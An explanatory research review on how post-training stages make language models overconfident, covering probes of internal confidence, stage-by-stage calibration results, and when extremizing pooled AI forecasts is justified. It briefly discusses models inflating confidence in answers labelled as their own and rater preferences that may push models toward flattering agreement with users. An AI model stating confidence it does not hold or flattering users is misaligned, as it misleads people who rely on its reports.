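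None of this shows that tuning caused the gap, because Sarfati and colleagues didn't test the models before tuning. Miao and Ungar found a gap in base models too. They had each model attempt every question 50 times and trained a probe to predict how often it would be right. In the base version of Qwen2.5-7B, the probe's output correlated at 0.80 with accuracy. A second probe predicted the confidence the model stated. The two probes relied on almost perpendicular directions in the activations, with a cosine similarity below 0.04 (0 means perpendicular and 1 means identical). Miao and Ungar conclude that the model's information about its accuracy is separate from the confidence it states.

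This is weaker evidence than it may seem, because most pairs of directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are close to perpendicular, and two probes with perpendicular weights can still make correlated predictions. But if stated confidence already doesn't track accuracy in base models, tuning can't be the only cause of the mismatch.

Tuning seems to leave much of the internal information in place. In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, Du (2025) found that the direction separating true statements from false ones is very similar in base and tuned models. Du also tested whether "entropy neurons", which control how spread out the output distribution is, explain why tuned models have different confidence. They did not account for the difference, although they would be a natural place for tuning to apply one temperature to everything.

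### Recovering the base model's confidence

*BaseCal* compares tuned models with their base models directly. In the simpler of its two methods, the tuned model answers a question and the base model calculates the probability of each token in that answer. The average of these probabilities is the confidence. The second method takes less compute because it doesn't run the base model on each new question. It uses a linear map to estimate the base model's final-layer activations from the tuned model's, then feeds the estimates into the base model's output layer. The map is trained on pairs of activations from the two models on the same text, without labels showing which answers are right.

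The team tested the map on OLMo 2 7B, an open model whose developers released a version from each stage of training. The calibration plots, which use trivia questions, show overconfidence after every stage of post-training and better calibration in the base model. These are the ECEs for the three tuned versions:

| Last stage completed | Answer probability | Stated confidence | Mapped to base model |
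|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction tuning | 0.163 | 0.300 | 0.058 |
| DPO | 0.196 | 0.227 | 0.027 |
| Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks | 0.212 | 0.205 | 0.031 |

The answer probabilities got worse at each stage while the stated confidence got better. If tuning simply changed one underlying belief, the two should have improved or worsened together. The mapped confidence stayed fairly well calibrated throughout, as one would expect if tuning had preserved the base model's information.

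*BaseCal* also fitted a single temperature to the tuned models' own answer probabilities, using questions with known answers, which helps to show whether one curve would have been enough. For Llama 3.1 8B on the trivia questions, this gave a Brier score of 0.170, compared with 0.172 for the base model's confidence and 0.185 for the mapped version. By this measure, the tuned model's rescaled probabilities were as useful as the base model's.

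On MMLU, the set of exam questions, the confidence scaled by a single temperature had a Brier score of 0.202, compared with 0.147 for the base model's confidence and 0.150 for the mapped version. All three had an ECE between 0.03 and 0.04. When calibration is about equal, a lower Brier score means the confidence separates right answers from wrong ones better, so the single temperature evidently failed to recover some of the information. Another single-temperature method did better, at 0.180, but was still much worse than the base model and the mapped version.

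The base model's confidence isn't always a good target. On SQuAD, a harder set of factual questions, its ECE for Llama's answers was 0.296. That was lower than the 0.526 for the tuned model's own probabilities but still far from calibrated, and a temperature fitted to known answers reduced the error to 0.091. So the claim that well-calibrated information survives tuning depends on the base model having had it, which may not be true for difficult questions.

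### The same answer from the model and from the user

If a model reported only its belief about an answer, its stated confidence shouldn't depend on who appears to have given that answer. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* tested this on six open models. The researchers showed each model an MMLU question with one of the four options as the answer, placed in either the model's turn or the user's. They measured the model's confidence in three ways: the probability it gives to the word "true" when asked whether the answer is correct, a written percentage, and a choice of phrase from "very low" to "very high".

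On average, models were more confident in an answer when it appeared as their own, by 15.8 points for the probability of "true", 18.1 for percentages and 26.8 for phrases. GPT-5.2 showed the same effect, with increases of 7.6, 11.2 and 22.2 points. One would expect flattery to have the opposite effect and make models more confident in the user's answers.

It can be rational for a model to trust its own answers more. A model that gets 70% of four-option questions right should be more confident in the option it chose than in one picked at random, which is right 25% of the time. But here the researchers put every option in the model's turn, including those it would not have chosen, so the label carried no information. The confidences across a question's four options should also total 100%, but the average totals were between 198% and 315% for answers labelled as the model's own, and between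 135% and 243% for answers labelled as the user's.

Moving an answer from one turn to another adds no evidence about whether it is right, so the difference must arise when the model produces its report. The shift also varied a great deal, so a constant correction could not undo it. The model gave some wrong answers almost no confidence when they were presented as the user's, but up to 60% when they were presented as its own.

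The chat format, which labels the turns of a conversation, explains only a small part of the damage to answer probabilities, though. When the researchers ran the tuned models without it, the average ECE was still 13.1 points higher than in the base models. Adding the chat format raised it by another 2.7 points. If tuning changes only what a model reports, most of that change must come from something other than the chat format.

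### Stated confidence since 2023

*Just Ask for Calibration* provided early evidence for this view. It suggested that asking a model to state its confidence as a number could get around the damage to its answer probabilities. On trivia questions, GPT-4's stated confidence had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.024, compared with 0.078 for its answer probabilities. For ChatGPT, the figures were 0.068 and 0.140. The researchers estimated both models' answer probabilities by asking each question ten times, because the probabilities weren't available directly. For Llama 2 70B, stated confidence had a lower ECE than answer probabilities (0.071 compared with 0.151) but was worse at identifying which answers were right.

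Later work has mostly been less favourable to stated confidence. In the experiments on models' own answers, written percentages were worse calibrated than the probability of "true" in all six tuned models. For Llama 3.1 8B, the ECE was 0.513 for written percentages and 0.233 for the probability of "true". That test was harsher than the 2023 one, because the models had to rate wrong options as well as the answers they would have given.

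Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, show that whether stated confidence or answer probability ranks answers better can depend on how the probability is measured. They kept fixed the answers and stated confidences of five open models on four sets of questions, and calculated the probability of each answer after different prompts. The average AUROC for answer probability was 0.568 when only the bare question came before the answer, and 0.757 with the prompt that had originally produced the answer. Stated confidence scored 0.702, between the two. In 8 of the 20 combinations of model and question set, changing the prompt clearly reversed which measure ranked the answers better.

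The average answer probability also rose from 15% to 73%, although the answers were the same. Since the ranking changed too, no single curve connects the two sets of probabilities. The effect was weaker in base models. Because a tuned model can have very different answer probabilities depending on the prompt, it is hard to say that tuning sharpened "the" answer probability.

*On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) also notes that models' stated confidence tends to cluster around a few numbers unless developers train for calibration, and that it distinguishes correct answers from errors less well than token probabilities do. *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* (2026) found no correlation between stated confidence and accuracy in instruction-tuned models on scientific questions, although some reasoning models did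 slightly better. If a model writes "95%" for almost everything, recalibrating that number can't recover information about which answers are more likely to be right, although the information may well survive in the model's activations.

### Whether the probe supplies the knowledge

A probe learns from outcomes, but its training does not change the model. With thousands of examples, a probe might learn that questions about football stadiums are easier than questions about court hearings. Its forecasts would then be calibrated because of what it learned from the answers, even if the model had no estimate of its own accuracy. The probes on Eternis-Forecaster reached an AUROC of about 0.76 using activations from the end of the prompt, before the model had reasoned or answered, so much of what they pick up may be the difficulty of the question.

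Sarfati and colleagues trained control probes on maths questions with randomly assigned labels, and these did no better than chance. This rules out that the real probes found patterns in noise, but they may still have learned which topics are easy. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) comes closer to ruling that out too. Its probes predicted success on maths and coding tasks much better than question length or wording did, and the difficulty they measured was specific to the model and different from difficulty for people. A probe that had only learned which topics people find hard would have measured human difficulty instead.

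*BaseCal* offers a better reply, because its linear map is trained without labels for which answers are right. The map has millions of parameters and learns from the base model, so it isn't a neutral reading of the tuned model. But when the map is used, its only information about a particular answer comes from the tuned model's activations, so it couldn't recover information that tuning had erased.

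Miao and Ungar's intervention is less helpful here. They used a probe to estimate how likely the model was to solve each problem, then added a vector to the activations that pushed the stated confidence towards that estimate. On maths problems, this reduced the ECE from 0.149 to 0.037 in Llama 3.1 8B, from 0.351 to 0.033 in Mistral 7B and from 0.360 to 0.107 in Qwen2.5-7B. This shows that one can control the number a model states. But the target came from a probe that relied on known answers, and the same method would work with a good target from outside the model.

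Probes also have limits. *No Answer Needed* (2026) reports that probes for accuracy carried over between sets of factual questions, where they beat stated confidence, but did poorly on questions that needed mathematical reasoning. Nor is a probe always better calibrated than stated confidence. Sarfati and colleagues tested a model specially trained to state calibrated confidence. On unfamiliar maths problems, its stated confidence had a lower ECE after recalibration than the probe did (0.125 against 0.143).

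### Whether unused information counts as a belief

Even if the information belongs to the model, it may not be a belief. A library also contains evidence for many conclusions that nobody has drawn. If a tuned model reports 95% and acts accordingly, but a researcher can compute 70% from its activations, saying that the model believes 95% is at least as natural as saying that it believes 70%.

One reply is that the internal signal moves with the model's behaviour. Sarfati and colleagues removed news articles from prompts or added misleading ones, and recorded how the stated forecast and the probe's estimate changed. The two moved in the same direction in 84% of cases. In the 107 cases where removing an article clearly changed the forecast but left the written reasoning unchanged, they still moved together 79% of the time. This shows that the signal and the forecast respond to the same evidence,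 but not that the signal causes the forecast, since the article could have changed each separately.

*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) tests causation by changing the models' activations. Steering their internal confidence changed how often they declined to answer. The paper attributes 67% of the total effect to the change in confidence and 26% to a change in how readily the models declined at a given level of confidence. *No Answer Needed*, which did not intervene on activations, found a related correlation between models saying "I don't know" and the probe predicting that they would be wrong.

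So the internal signal appears to guide at least one decision, which makes it more plausible to call it a belief than information that only a researcher uses. It may still have little influence on the number a model writes, though some evidence suggests that training can strengthen that influence. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) compared a model before and after training it to state calibrated confidence, and found that the main change was in the late layers, where the model turns its internal state into a number. The paper interprets this to mean that the signal was already there, but the same pattern could appear if training had also improved the signal.

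## Which training stage causes the overconfidence

A language model usually goes through several stages of training after the base stage, and any of them could cause its overconfidence. OpenAI's plots for GPT-4 and Merrill and colleagues' comparison of Llama 3.1 models can't show which stage is responsible, because both compare a model before and after all of its post-training. Studies that test a model after each stage find that preference tuning adds overconfidence, but so do instruction tuning, which comes before it, and reinforcement learning on checkable answers, which often comes after.

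### Early results that disagreed

Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment*, attributed most of the overconfidence to instruction tuning. They trained LLaMA 7B, an early open model from Meta, on example answers for three epochs (passes through the data) and then applied RLHF. They measured the probability the model gave to its own choice on three tasks: continuing ordinary text, filling in names in Wikipedia articles, and answering the exam questions in MMLU. Instruction tuning generally raised the ECE, and further epochs usually raised it more. Three epochs of RLHF caused no significant further increase.

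Fine-tuning on Alpaca, a set that a GPT model generated from 175 seed tasks, harmed calibration more than fine-tuning on an equal number of examples written by volunteers. Zhu and colleagues suggest that this was because Alpaca's answers are more alike. The harm was also much smaller when they used LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small number of added ones.

This makes their RLHF result hard to interpret, because they used LoRA for that stage too. They also started RLHF from the Alpaca-trained model, which was already poorly calibrated, and used preferences from GPT-4 rather than people.

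Oh and Hwang (2024), in *Does Alignment Tuning Really Break LLMs' Internal Confidence?*, questioned whether tuning always harms calibration. They compared base and tuned models from six families on five sets of multiple-choice questions. In some cases ECE fell after tuning, as it did for Llama 3 8B on the humanities questions in MMLU. The result also depended on whether they took confidence from the text of each option or from its letter. Calibration got worse for every model on every task under their strictest test, which used the letters and an error measure that checks the probabilities of all the options, not just the chosen one.

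Oh and Hwang didn't separate the stages, but in the strictest test, the models' ranking by relative increase in error barely changed between tasks. OLMo 7B always had the largest increase and Qwen2 72B the smallest. They attribute the ranking mainly to differences in tuning data and algorithms. Since then, several developers of open models have released a version from each training stage, which allows a more direct test.

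### Stage by stage in an open model

Huang and colleagues asked Tülu 3 8B, an open model based on Llama 3.1 8B, their 22,267 factual questions after each stage of its training. They measured confidence as the geometric mean of the answer's token probabilities.

| Last stage completed | Answers with 95% confidence or more | Share of those that were wrong | Number wrong | First-token entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
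| Base | 6.8% | 4% | 63 | 3.63 |
| Instruction tuning | 14.4% | 8% | 258 | 2.82 |
| DPO | 24.1% | 12% | 621 | 2.15 |
| Reinforcement learning on checkable answers | 28.5% | 13% | 852 | 1.94 |

By the end of post-training, the model gave about four times as many highly confident answers, and the error rate among them had tripled. An error rate above 5% doesn't prove overconfidence, because a mean of 95% per token gives a three-token answer a probability of only about 86%. But the answers were about three tokens long at every stage, so length can't explain much of the increase in the error rate. Similarly, *BaseCal* reports that the ECE of OLMo 2 7B's answer probabilities rose with each stage of post-training.

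It is less clear which stage contributed most to the overconfidence. Entropy measures how spread out the probabilities are. An entropy of 3.63 is equivalent to a choice among about 38 equally likely tokens, and the entropies after the three later stages are equivalent to about 17, 9 and 7. Instruction tuning reduced entropy slightly more than DPO did. But DPO added the largest number of confident errors, 363, compared with 195 for instruction tuning and 231 for the final stage.

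Counting errors above a fixed confidence threshold tends to attribute overconfidence to later stages. Suppose two stages each multiply the log-odds by 1.6, for a combined factor close to the 2.5 that Kadavath and colleagues found. An answer that starts at 80% goes to 90% after the first stage and 97% after the second. Only the second stage takes it past 95%, although both multiply the log-odds by the same amount. The formula for preference tuning also starts from the instruction-tuned model's probabilities, so any sharpening it produces multiplies the effect of instruction tuning.

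Huang and colleagues also tested Zephyr 7B, a tuned version of Mistral 7B, but those results are harder to interpret. Confident errors went from 186 in the base model to 13 after instruction tuning and 655 after DPO. The drop to 13 is mostly due to longer answers. The instruction-tuned model replied in sentences of about 11 tokens, and few sentences reach a mean probability of 95% per token because they can be worded in many ways. First-token entropy fell by similar amounts at the two stages, but when a model answers in sentences, the first token may be a word like "The", which carries little information about the answer.

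Some of the effect of instruction tuning may come from the chat format, which models usually learn at that stage. Removing the chat format cut confident errors in the tuned Llama 3 8B by 83%, from 637 to 108, compared with 18 in the base model. In Mistral 7B, it cut them by 47%. Huang and colleagues conclude that the weights matter more than the format, but this is hard to reconcile with the Llama result.

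### More preference tuning on the same model

A cleaner way to test preference tuning is to apply more of it and change nothing else. Huang and colleagues did this with the instruction-tuned Mistral 7B, using preference pairs from UltraFeedback, a dataset of AI judgements. The model made 1,615 confident errors before this training, 1,630 after one epoch of DPO, and 2,409 after eight. Between the first and eighth epochs, the ECE rose from 0.282 to 0.391 and accuracy fell from 47.6% to 43.8%. Most of the increase in ECE came from higher confidence, and about a third came from the loss of accuracy.

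This is good evidence that DPO can cause overconfidence by itself, though developers rarely train for eight epochs on the same pairs. In Qwen3 8B, DPO did not produce the same runaway growth in the gap between the top two tokens, so the effect isn't universal.

Huang and colleagues explain the effect through DPO's loss. For one pair of answers it is

−log σ(β × gap)

where the gap is how much more tuning has raised the log probability of the preferred answer than that of the rejected one, and σ turns log-odds into a probability. The loss keeps falling as the gap widens, so training always has a reason to widen it further.

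This is true only when every judgement of a pair favours the same answer. If 70% of raters prefer one answer and the data include all of their judgements, the loss is lowest when β × gap is 0.85, the log-odds of 70%. Similarly, if the instruction-tuning data contain only one answer to a question, the log loss keeps falling until the model gives that answer a probability of 100%. In both cases, data in which similar questions have different outcomes keep the probabilities from becoming extreme.

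Huang and colleagues also tried limiting how far DPO could widen the gap. With the limit, confident errors fell to 1,480 after ten epochs and accuracy stayed at 47.6%. The ECE still rose from 0.279 to 0.363, so the limit prevented many confident errors but did not preserve overall calibration.

### One model trained three ways

In *Know When You're Wrong*, Xie, Liu and Yao (2026) compared training methods directly. They took Qwen3-4B-Instruct, an already tuned model from Alibaba, and trained one copy with supervised fine-tuning, one with DPO and one with GRPO, a common form of reinforcement learning. They trained all three on the same 35,000 examples for 1,600 steps.

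The tests covered seven tasks, including reading comprehension, common-sense questions, school mathematics and trivia. For multiple-choice tasks, confidence was the probability of the chosen label, rescaled so that the probabilities of all the allowed labels added up to 100%. For open-ended tasks, the model answered and then judged whether its answer was correct, and its confidence was the probability of "Yes" relative to "No". These are the averages across the seven tasks:

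| Training | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 78.2% | 0.163 | 0.806 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 82.0% | 0.034 | 0.879 |
| GRPO | 80.6% | 0.135 | 0.809 |
| DPO | 81.3% | 0.117 | 0.785 |

Xie and colleagues say that GRPO and DPO made the model's confidence less reliable, but the ECE fell under both. Most of that fall came from better accuracy. Under GRPO, accuracy rose by 2.4 points and the ECE fell by 2.8. So neither method repaired the overconfidence, but the only sign that either made confidence less informative is the lower AUROC under DPO.

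The results look much like extremizing. Xie and colleagues sorted the answers to each task into ten equal groups by confidence. On trivia questions without supporting documents, the GRPO model's confidence averaged 0% or 1% in the five lowest groups, although 14% to 44% of the answers in each were right. It averaged 100% in the top four groups, where 79% to 96% were right. Confidence jumped from one extreme to the other where about half of the answers were right. After supervised training, confidence averaged 46% in the group with 44% right and 64% in the group with 64% right.

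GRPO's reward explains the jump. It gave 1 for a correct "Yes" or "No" and 0 otherwise, so a model with a 44% chance of being right gets the highest average reward by always saying "No". Extremizing a 44% forecast away from 50% by a very large factor gives the same result. A program checked the answers, so raters' preferences played no part.

Tiny differences between the extreme confidences still gave some information about which answers were correct. In the starting model's answers on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions, nine of the ten confidence groups had an average confidence that rounds to 100%. Yet accuracy rose steadily from 65% in the lowest of those nine to 99.7% in the highest.

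This matters for anyone who relies on a confidence threshold. In one experiment, the system looked up documents only when its confidence in a trivia answer was below a threshold. Raising the threshold from 10% to 90% barely changed how often the starting model looked up documents, from 25% of questions to 31%. After supervised training, the same change raised the share from about 2% to 84%. With the threshold at 70%, the system looked up documents for 58% of questions and got 95% of the accuracy gain from always looking them up.

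To correct the overconfidence, Xie and colleagues recommend a short round of supervised training after reinforcement learning. For mathematics and trivia, they trained the model on its own correct answers, which preserved its usual style of reasoning. Accuracy on the mathematics dataset was 92.5% before this training. It rose to 94.6% when they used the model's own solutions, but fell to 83.1% when they used the dataset's original solutions.

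The comparison is better evidence about how to repair overconfidence than about what causes it. Qwen3-4B-Instruct had already gone through reinforcement learning, so the experiment doesn't show what GRPO or DPO would do to a well-calibrated model. The supervised training also differed from ordinary instruction tuning, because it used correct labels for the same seven tasks the model was tested on, including labels for whether the model's own answers were right. Fitting those labels with log loss is close to recalibrating a forecaster on past outcomes, so the model's good calibration afterward is not surprising.

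The DPO version of the data was also artificial. The rejected answers were random wrong labels for multiple-choice questions and self-assessments, and empty for open-ended tasks. Training on this data tests the DPO algorithm, but not the effect of training on people's preferences.

### Reinforcement learning on checkable answers

In *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs*, Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues at Amazon found a similar pattern in Qwen3 models of three sizes. They used either supervised fine-tuning or GRPO to train each model on one of two tasks, answering common-sense questions or deciding whether prompts were safe, with 500 examples for each task. They measured confidence as the probability of the token that gave the final decision.

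On common-sense questions, the smallest model had an ECE of 0.299 before this training, 0.074 after supervised training and 0.244 after GRPO. For the largest, the figures were 0.168, 0.060 and 0.148. Supervised training also improved calibration on related datasets that the models hadn't trained on. GRPO improved accuracy more, and Yaldiz and colleagues attribute most of its small improvement in ECE to the gain in accuracy.

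They then looked for the source of the overconfidence in the reasoning the models write before a decision. For each question, they sampled 64 answers from the models before the new training. Between 95% and nearly 100% of the final decisions had a probability above 99%, whether or not they were right. GRPO makes better-rewarded samples more likely, so it had almost no moderately confident samples to reinforce, and its reward would not have favoured them anyway.

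In another test, they replaced a model's reasoning with reasoning that had led to the opposite decision on a different question. The model switched its decision in 92% to 100% of cases, usually with near certainty. The final token therefore mostly repeats the conclusion of the reasoning and gives little indication of how reliable that reasoning was.

This also means that the final token's probability isn't the model's overall probability for the answer. Suppose the reasoning leads to "safe" in seven out of ten attempts and to "unsafe" in the other three, and the final token has a probability of 99% each time. The model's chance of answering "safe" is about 70%, which may be well calibrated. The GRPO models reasoned before deciding and the supervised ones did not, so some of the difference in ECE between them may come from the reasoning rather than the training.

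Other evidence suggests that reinforcement learning does narrow the whole distribution of answers. *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* (2025) tested a later Tülu model on competition mathematics before and after this stage. Reinforcement learning made the model more likely to find a right answer within 16 attempts at a problem, but less likely to find one within 256. One would expect this if training had concentrated probability on the model's usual answers and made rarer ones, including some right ones, much less likely.

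The effect on calibration may be small when earlier stages have already sharpened the model. In Tülu 3, the error rate among highly confident answers rose only from 12% to 13% at this stage. Confidence can also remain useful for ranking answers. *Post-Training Shifts Confidence* (2026) compared training methods on mathematics problems and found that, after reinforcement learning, confidence over a whole chain of reasoning was the most reliable for combining several attempts. Supervised training gave the best signal for deciding when to stop reasoning early.

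Yaldiz and colleagues reduced the overconfidence by changing how GRPO treats the final token. Their method trains the model towards full confidence in a decision when it is right, and towards equal probabilities for all the options when it is wrong. For the smallest model on common-sense questions, this lowered the ECE from 0.244 to 0.160 with almost no change in accuracy. But a model that fit these targets perfectly would still be overconfident. If it is right on 70% of a group of yes-or-no questions it can't tell apart, the average target for its chosen answer is 0.7 × 100% + 0.3 × 50%, or 85%.

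### When supervised training narrows or widens the output

Supervised training damaged calibration in Zhu and colleagues' study but repaired it in Xie and colleagues', which used a similar method on different data. A model learns calibrated probabilities if its training data show how often each kind of answer is right. When the data are polished answers from another model, the model being trained learns how often that other model would write each answer, even for questions where it doesn't know the facts itself.

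Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, studied how closely supervised training matches the spread of answers in its data. They measured spread by the probability that two independent answers to the same question are identical. If 70% of people say "yes" and 30% say "no", that probability is 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58. Compared with these people, a model's answers vary too little if it says "yes" 95% of the time (0.905) and too much if it says "yes" half of the time (0.5).

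Training on limited data can make a model's answers either too narrow or too varied. Random error between training runs makes them too narrow on average. Suppose the correct rate of "yes" is 70%, so that two sampled answers should match with probability 0.58. If half of the training runs produce a model that says "yes" 60% of the time and half produce one that says it 80% of the time, the average probability of a match is 0.60. But a consistent error can outweigh this effect. If every run produces a model that says "yes" 60% of the time, the probability of a match is 0.52, and the answers are too varied.

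Skobelev and colleagues then fine-tuned four small instruction-tuned models on answers to three large surveys. At first, three of the four repeated themselves too much, typically 1.6 to 2.9 times as much as the survey respondents. With enough data, all four came close to the human level. For programming problems, the researchers measured how similar two solutions were. The models started at 0.74 to 1.64 times the human level and moved towards it from above or below. A model that matches survey frequencies gives calibrated forecasts of how a random respondent will answer, so these results are evidence that supervised training needn't sharpen a model's probabilities.

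The Olmo 3 models show how much the data matter in practice. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* measured how much answers to the same prompt differed in meaning, across 15 tasks. The changes are in percentage points of the base model's diversity:

| Version | Instruction tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Diversity left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
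| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |

The Think version learned from reasoning written by only two other models, and almost all of its loss of diversity came at instruction tuning. The Instruct version had more varied examples and lost much more diversity at DPO. Its instruction tuning started from the Think version's instruction-tuned model, so the broader data restored some diversity.

When the developers applied reinforcement learning directly to the base model, the resulting models kept 93% of its diversity. Reinforcement learning may be fairly harmless by itself, but it may also have changed these models very little. Their accuracy on school mathematics was 49% to 61%, close to the base model's 56% and far below the Think version's 93%.

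Less diversity doesn't always mean overconfidence, because a model's answers also become less varied when it goes from being right half of the time to always being right. In one programming task, only 38% of the lost diversity was among correct answers, compared with 83% on a test of following instructions.

Instruction tuning can also change how a model uses evidence. *Represented but misread* asked six base models and their tuned versions whether German texts were written by people or by AI. On average, the tuned models' answers separated the two kinds of text less well than the base models' answers did. In two models that had a version from each training stage, this decline happened during instruction tuning.

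Whether post-training helped or hurt again depended on the data and the task. Post-training improved the models' judgements of whether negated statements were true. Adding 2,000 labelled news texts to the instruction data improved judgements of newspaper and textbook passages but made judgements of chat messages worse than chance.

In the same study, the models were told what share of the texts came from AI. If that share rises from 50% to 80%, the log-odds that a text is AI-written should rise by 1.39. Base models adjusted too little, while most tuned models adjusted too much. Adjusting too much amounts to extremizing the base-rate information, and it could make a forecast too extreme even if the model weighed all the other evidence correctly.

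### How much of the blame belongs to preference tuning

Preference tuning causes a substantial part of the overconfidence. In Tülu 3, DPO accounted for about 40% of the fall in entropy and 46% of the added confident errors, and in Mistral 7B more DPO led to more such errors. However, instruction tuning on narrow data can cause as much overconfidence. Its training penalty still favours calibrated probabilities, but they are calibrated to the example answers and not to the facts.

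Reward-driven training in general gives a model an incentive to pick the most likely answer every time, so replacing raters with automatic checks would not remove this cause of overconfidence.

Only the effects of raters' tastes, such as a liking for typical text or for agreement with the user, are specific to preference tuning. These tastes could push a model towards an answer even when it is no more likely to be right, which a reward for correctness would not do. The comparisons of training stages give almost no evidence of how large these effects are, because Zhu and colleagues used rankings from GPT-4, Xie and colleagues used random wrong labels, and Huang and colleagues used AI judgements for their repeated DPO. To measure the effects, someone would have to train the same base model twice on the same pairs of answers, once with people's preferences and once with labels for which answer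 is correct, and compare the calibration of the two resulting models.

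## When sharpening a tuned model's forecast is justified

Whichever training stage made a model overconfident, the decision to push its forecasts further outward depends on how much separate evidence they contain and how far training has already moved them. An extremizing factor above 1 is hard to justify for a single model working from one set of documents. It is easier to justify when forecasts come from sources with different information, but language models from different companies seem to have more in common than one might expect.

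### Noise and information

Suppose two forecasts of the same event are 60% and 80%. If one model read the same articles twice and happened to weigh them differently, the difference is noise, and the average of 70% is the best available answer. But if each forecast uses an article that the other didn't, the evidence is independent, and the prior is even, then the odds of 1.5 and 4 multiply to 6. The right answer is then 86%, which is higher than either forecast.

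Averaging forecasts helps whether they differ because of evidence or noise. *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues, 2026) points out that the squared error of an average equals the average squared error of the forecasts minus their variance. This is true whatever causes the disagreement, so an improvement from averaging doesn't show that the forecasters had different evidence. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (Douven, 2026) similarly distinguishes a crowd whose errors are weakly correlated from one whose estimates are merely spread out. Extremizing recovers evidence that averaging has diluted, which it can't do if the forecasts differed only because of noise.

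Noise is one reason to extremize an average. *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme* explains that the probability scale is compressed near 0% and 100%, so random errors pull an average towards 50%. If the right forecast is 95% and two runs miss it by 1.5 in log-odds in opposite directions, they give 81% and 99%, which average 90%. The median of many runs doesn't have this problem. But in the AIA Forecaster's test, the median of ten runs scored 0.1138 and the mean 0.1140, so compression can't explain much of the gain from extremizing there.

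### Counting the same push twice

If two forecasters start from even odds and each reach 70% from independent evidence, their odds of 7 to 3 multiply to 49 to 9, so the pooled forecast should be 84%. This is the same as doubling the average log-odds.

If tuning has already pushed each forecast from 70% to 79%, multiplying its log-odds by about 1.57, the same rule gives 93%, although nobody has learned anything new. Three forecasters with independent evidence who all said 70% would justify about the same figure.

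If the true probability is 84%, the forecast of 93% adds about 0.008 to the expected Brier score, while leaving the tuned average at 79% would add only 0.003. Tuning has accidentally done part of the extremizing, so the correct factor for these two forecasters is 2/1.57, or about 1.3, instead of 2. If the forecasters had shared all their evidence, the right answer would still be 70%, and the factor would have to be 0.64.

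More generally, the right factor is roughly the effective number of independent forecasters divided by the factor tuning has already applied. Tuning acted like a factor of about 2.5 for the assistant that Kadavath and colleagues tested, so pushing its forecasts outward would make sense only with more than 2.5 effectively independent forecasters.

### One forecast from one model

A single calibrated forecast calls for a factor of 1, because there is no second source whose evidence could be added.

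For a tuned model, the right factor will often be lower, because tuning may have already sharpened the forecast and a single run contains noise that averaging would have reduced. A factor above 1 is appropriate only if the model's past forecasts were too cautious, as o3's probably were. The factor then corrects a known error in that model, which is unrelated to combining evidence.

### Many runs on the same evidence

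If a model answers a question repeatedly from the same documents, the runs share almost all their information. They differ mainly because word choice is partly random, although one run may bring up a relevant fact that another doesn't.

Aitchison and colleagues tested this arrangement, doing the research once for each question and giving the results to every model. They argue that a second forecast from the same model adds only a fraction of the information that a less similar model of comparable skill would provide.

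Averaging such runs removes noise but not the overconfidence they all share. If tuning moves every run from 70% to 79%, the average of a thousand runs will still be 79%. The right factor is therefore about the same as for a single noise-free run, and a factor above 1 is again justified only by a record of underconfidence.

### Runs that search separately

It is harder to judge how much evidence the runs share when each run chooses its own searches. In Alur and colleagues' system, one run can find an important article that another misses. But all the runs use the same model and search provider, and the spread of their forecasts suggested that separate evidence could justify moving the average only about 4% further from the base rate.

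More runs do not solve this, because they reduce only the error due to scatter, and the remaining error is common to all the runs. The error due to scatter is inversely proportional to the number of runs, so five runs remove 80% of it and fifteen remove 93%. On 1,610 questions from a prediction market, the system's Brier score improved sharply from one to five runs and only modestly from five to fifteen.

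Developers could instead reduce the overlap. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey, describes research in which agents received separate sets of evidence. This avoided herding and led to more substantive revisions than giving all the agents the same evidence. The survey recommends that developers report how much evidence their agents share.

That number would help to set the factor, since the best amount of extremizing depends on overlap in the model of Satopää and colleagues. For ten runs that each have a small part of the total evidence, their formula gives roughly these factors:

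| Evidence that any two runs share | Factor if runs are calibrated | Factor if tuning already applied 1.57 |
|---|---|---|
| All | 1.00 | 0.64 |
| 90% | 1.10 | 0.70 |
| 50% | 1.82 | 1.16 |
| 20% | 3.57 | 2.27 |

Forecasts already sharpened this much need to be made less extreme if the runs share more than about 60% of their evidence. Knowledge from training counts as shared evidence, so even runs that use entirely different documents share some evidence.

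### Different models

Models from different companies often make the same mistakes, so they offer less independent evidence than they might seem to. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, although 98.4% of questions were answered correctly by at least one model. If 15 models were each right on 80% of yes-or-no questions and their errors were independent, a majority vote would be right more than 99% of the time. Extremizing the combined forecast of real models as though their errors were independent would make it severely overconfident.

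The problem may get worse as models improve. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models agreed more often when both were wrong. Two models with no publicly stated connection, one from Google and one from Writer, gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions that both missed.

A high correlation between forecasters' errors doesn't show that they shared evidence. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro to forecast 568 events that had already been resolved on Metaculus, a forecasting website. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, and Spiro takes this to mean that the models were effectively one source with noise. But each error is the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for all three models, which raises the correlation. Suppose half of all events happen and two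 calibrated forecasters, with independent evidence, each say either 70% or 30%. Their errors have a correlation of 0.84, which is higher than the models' 0.77.

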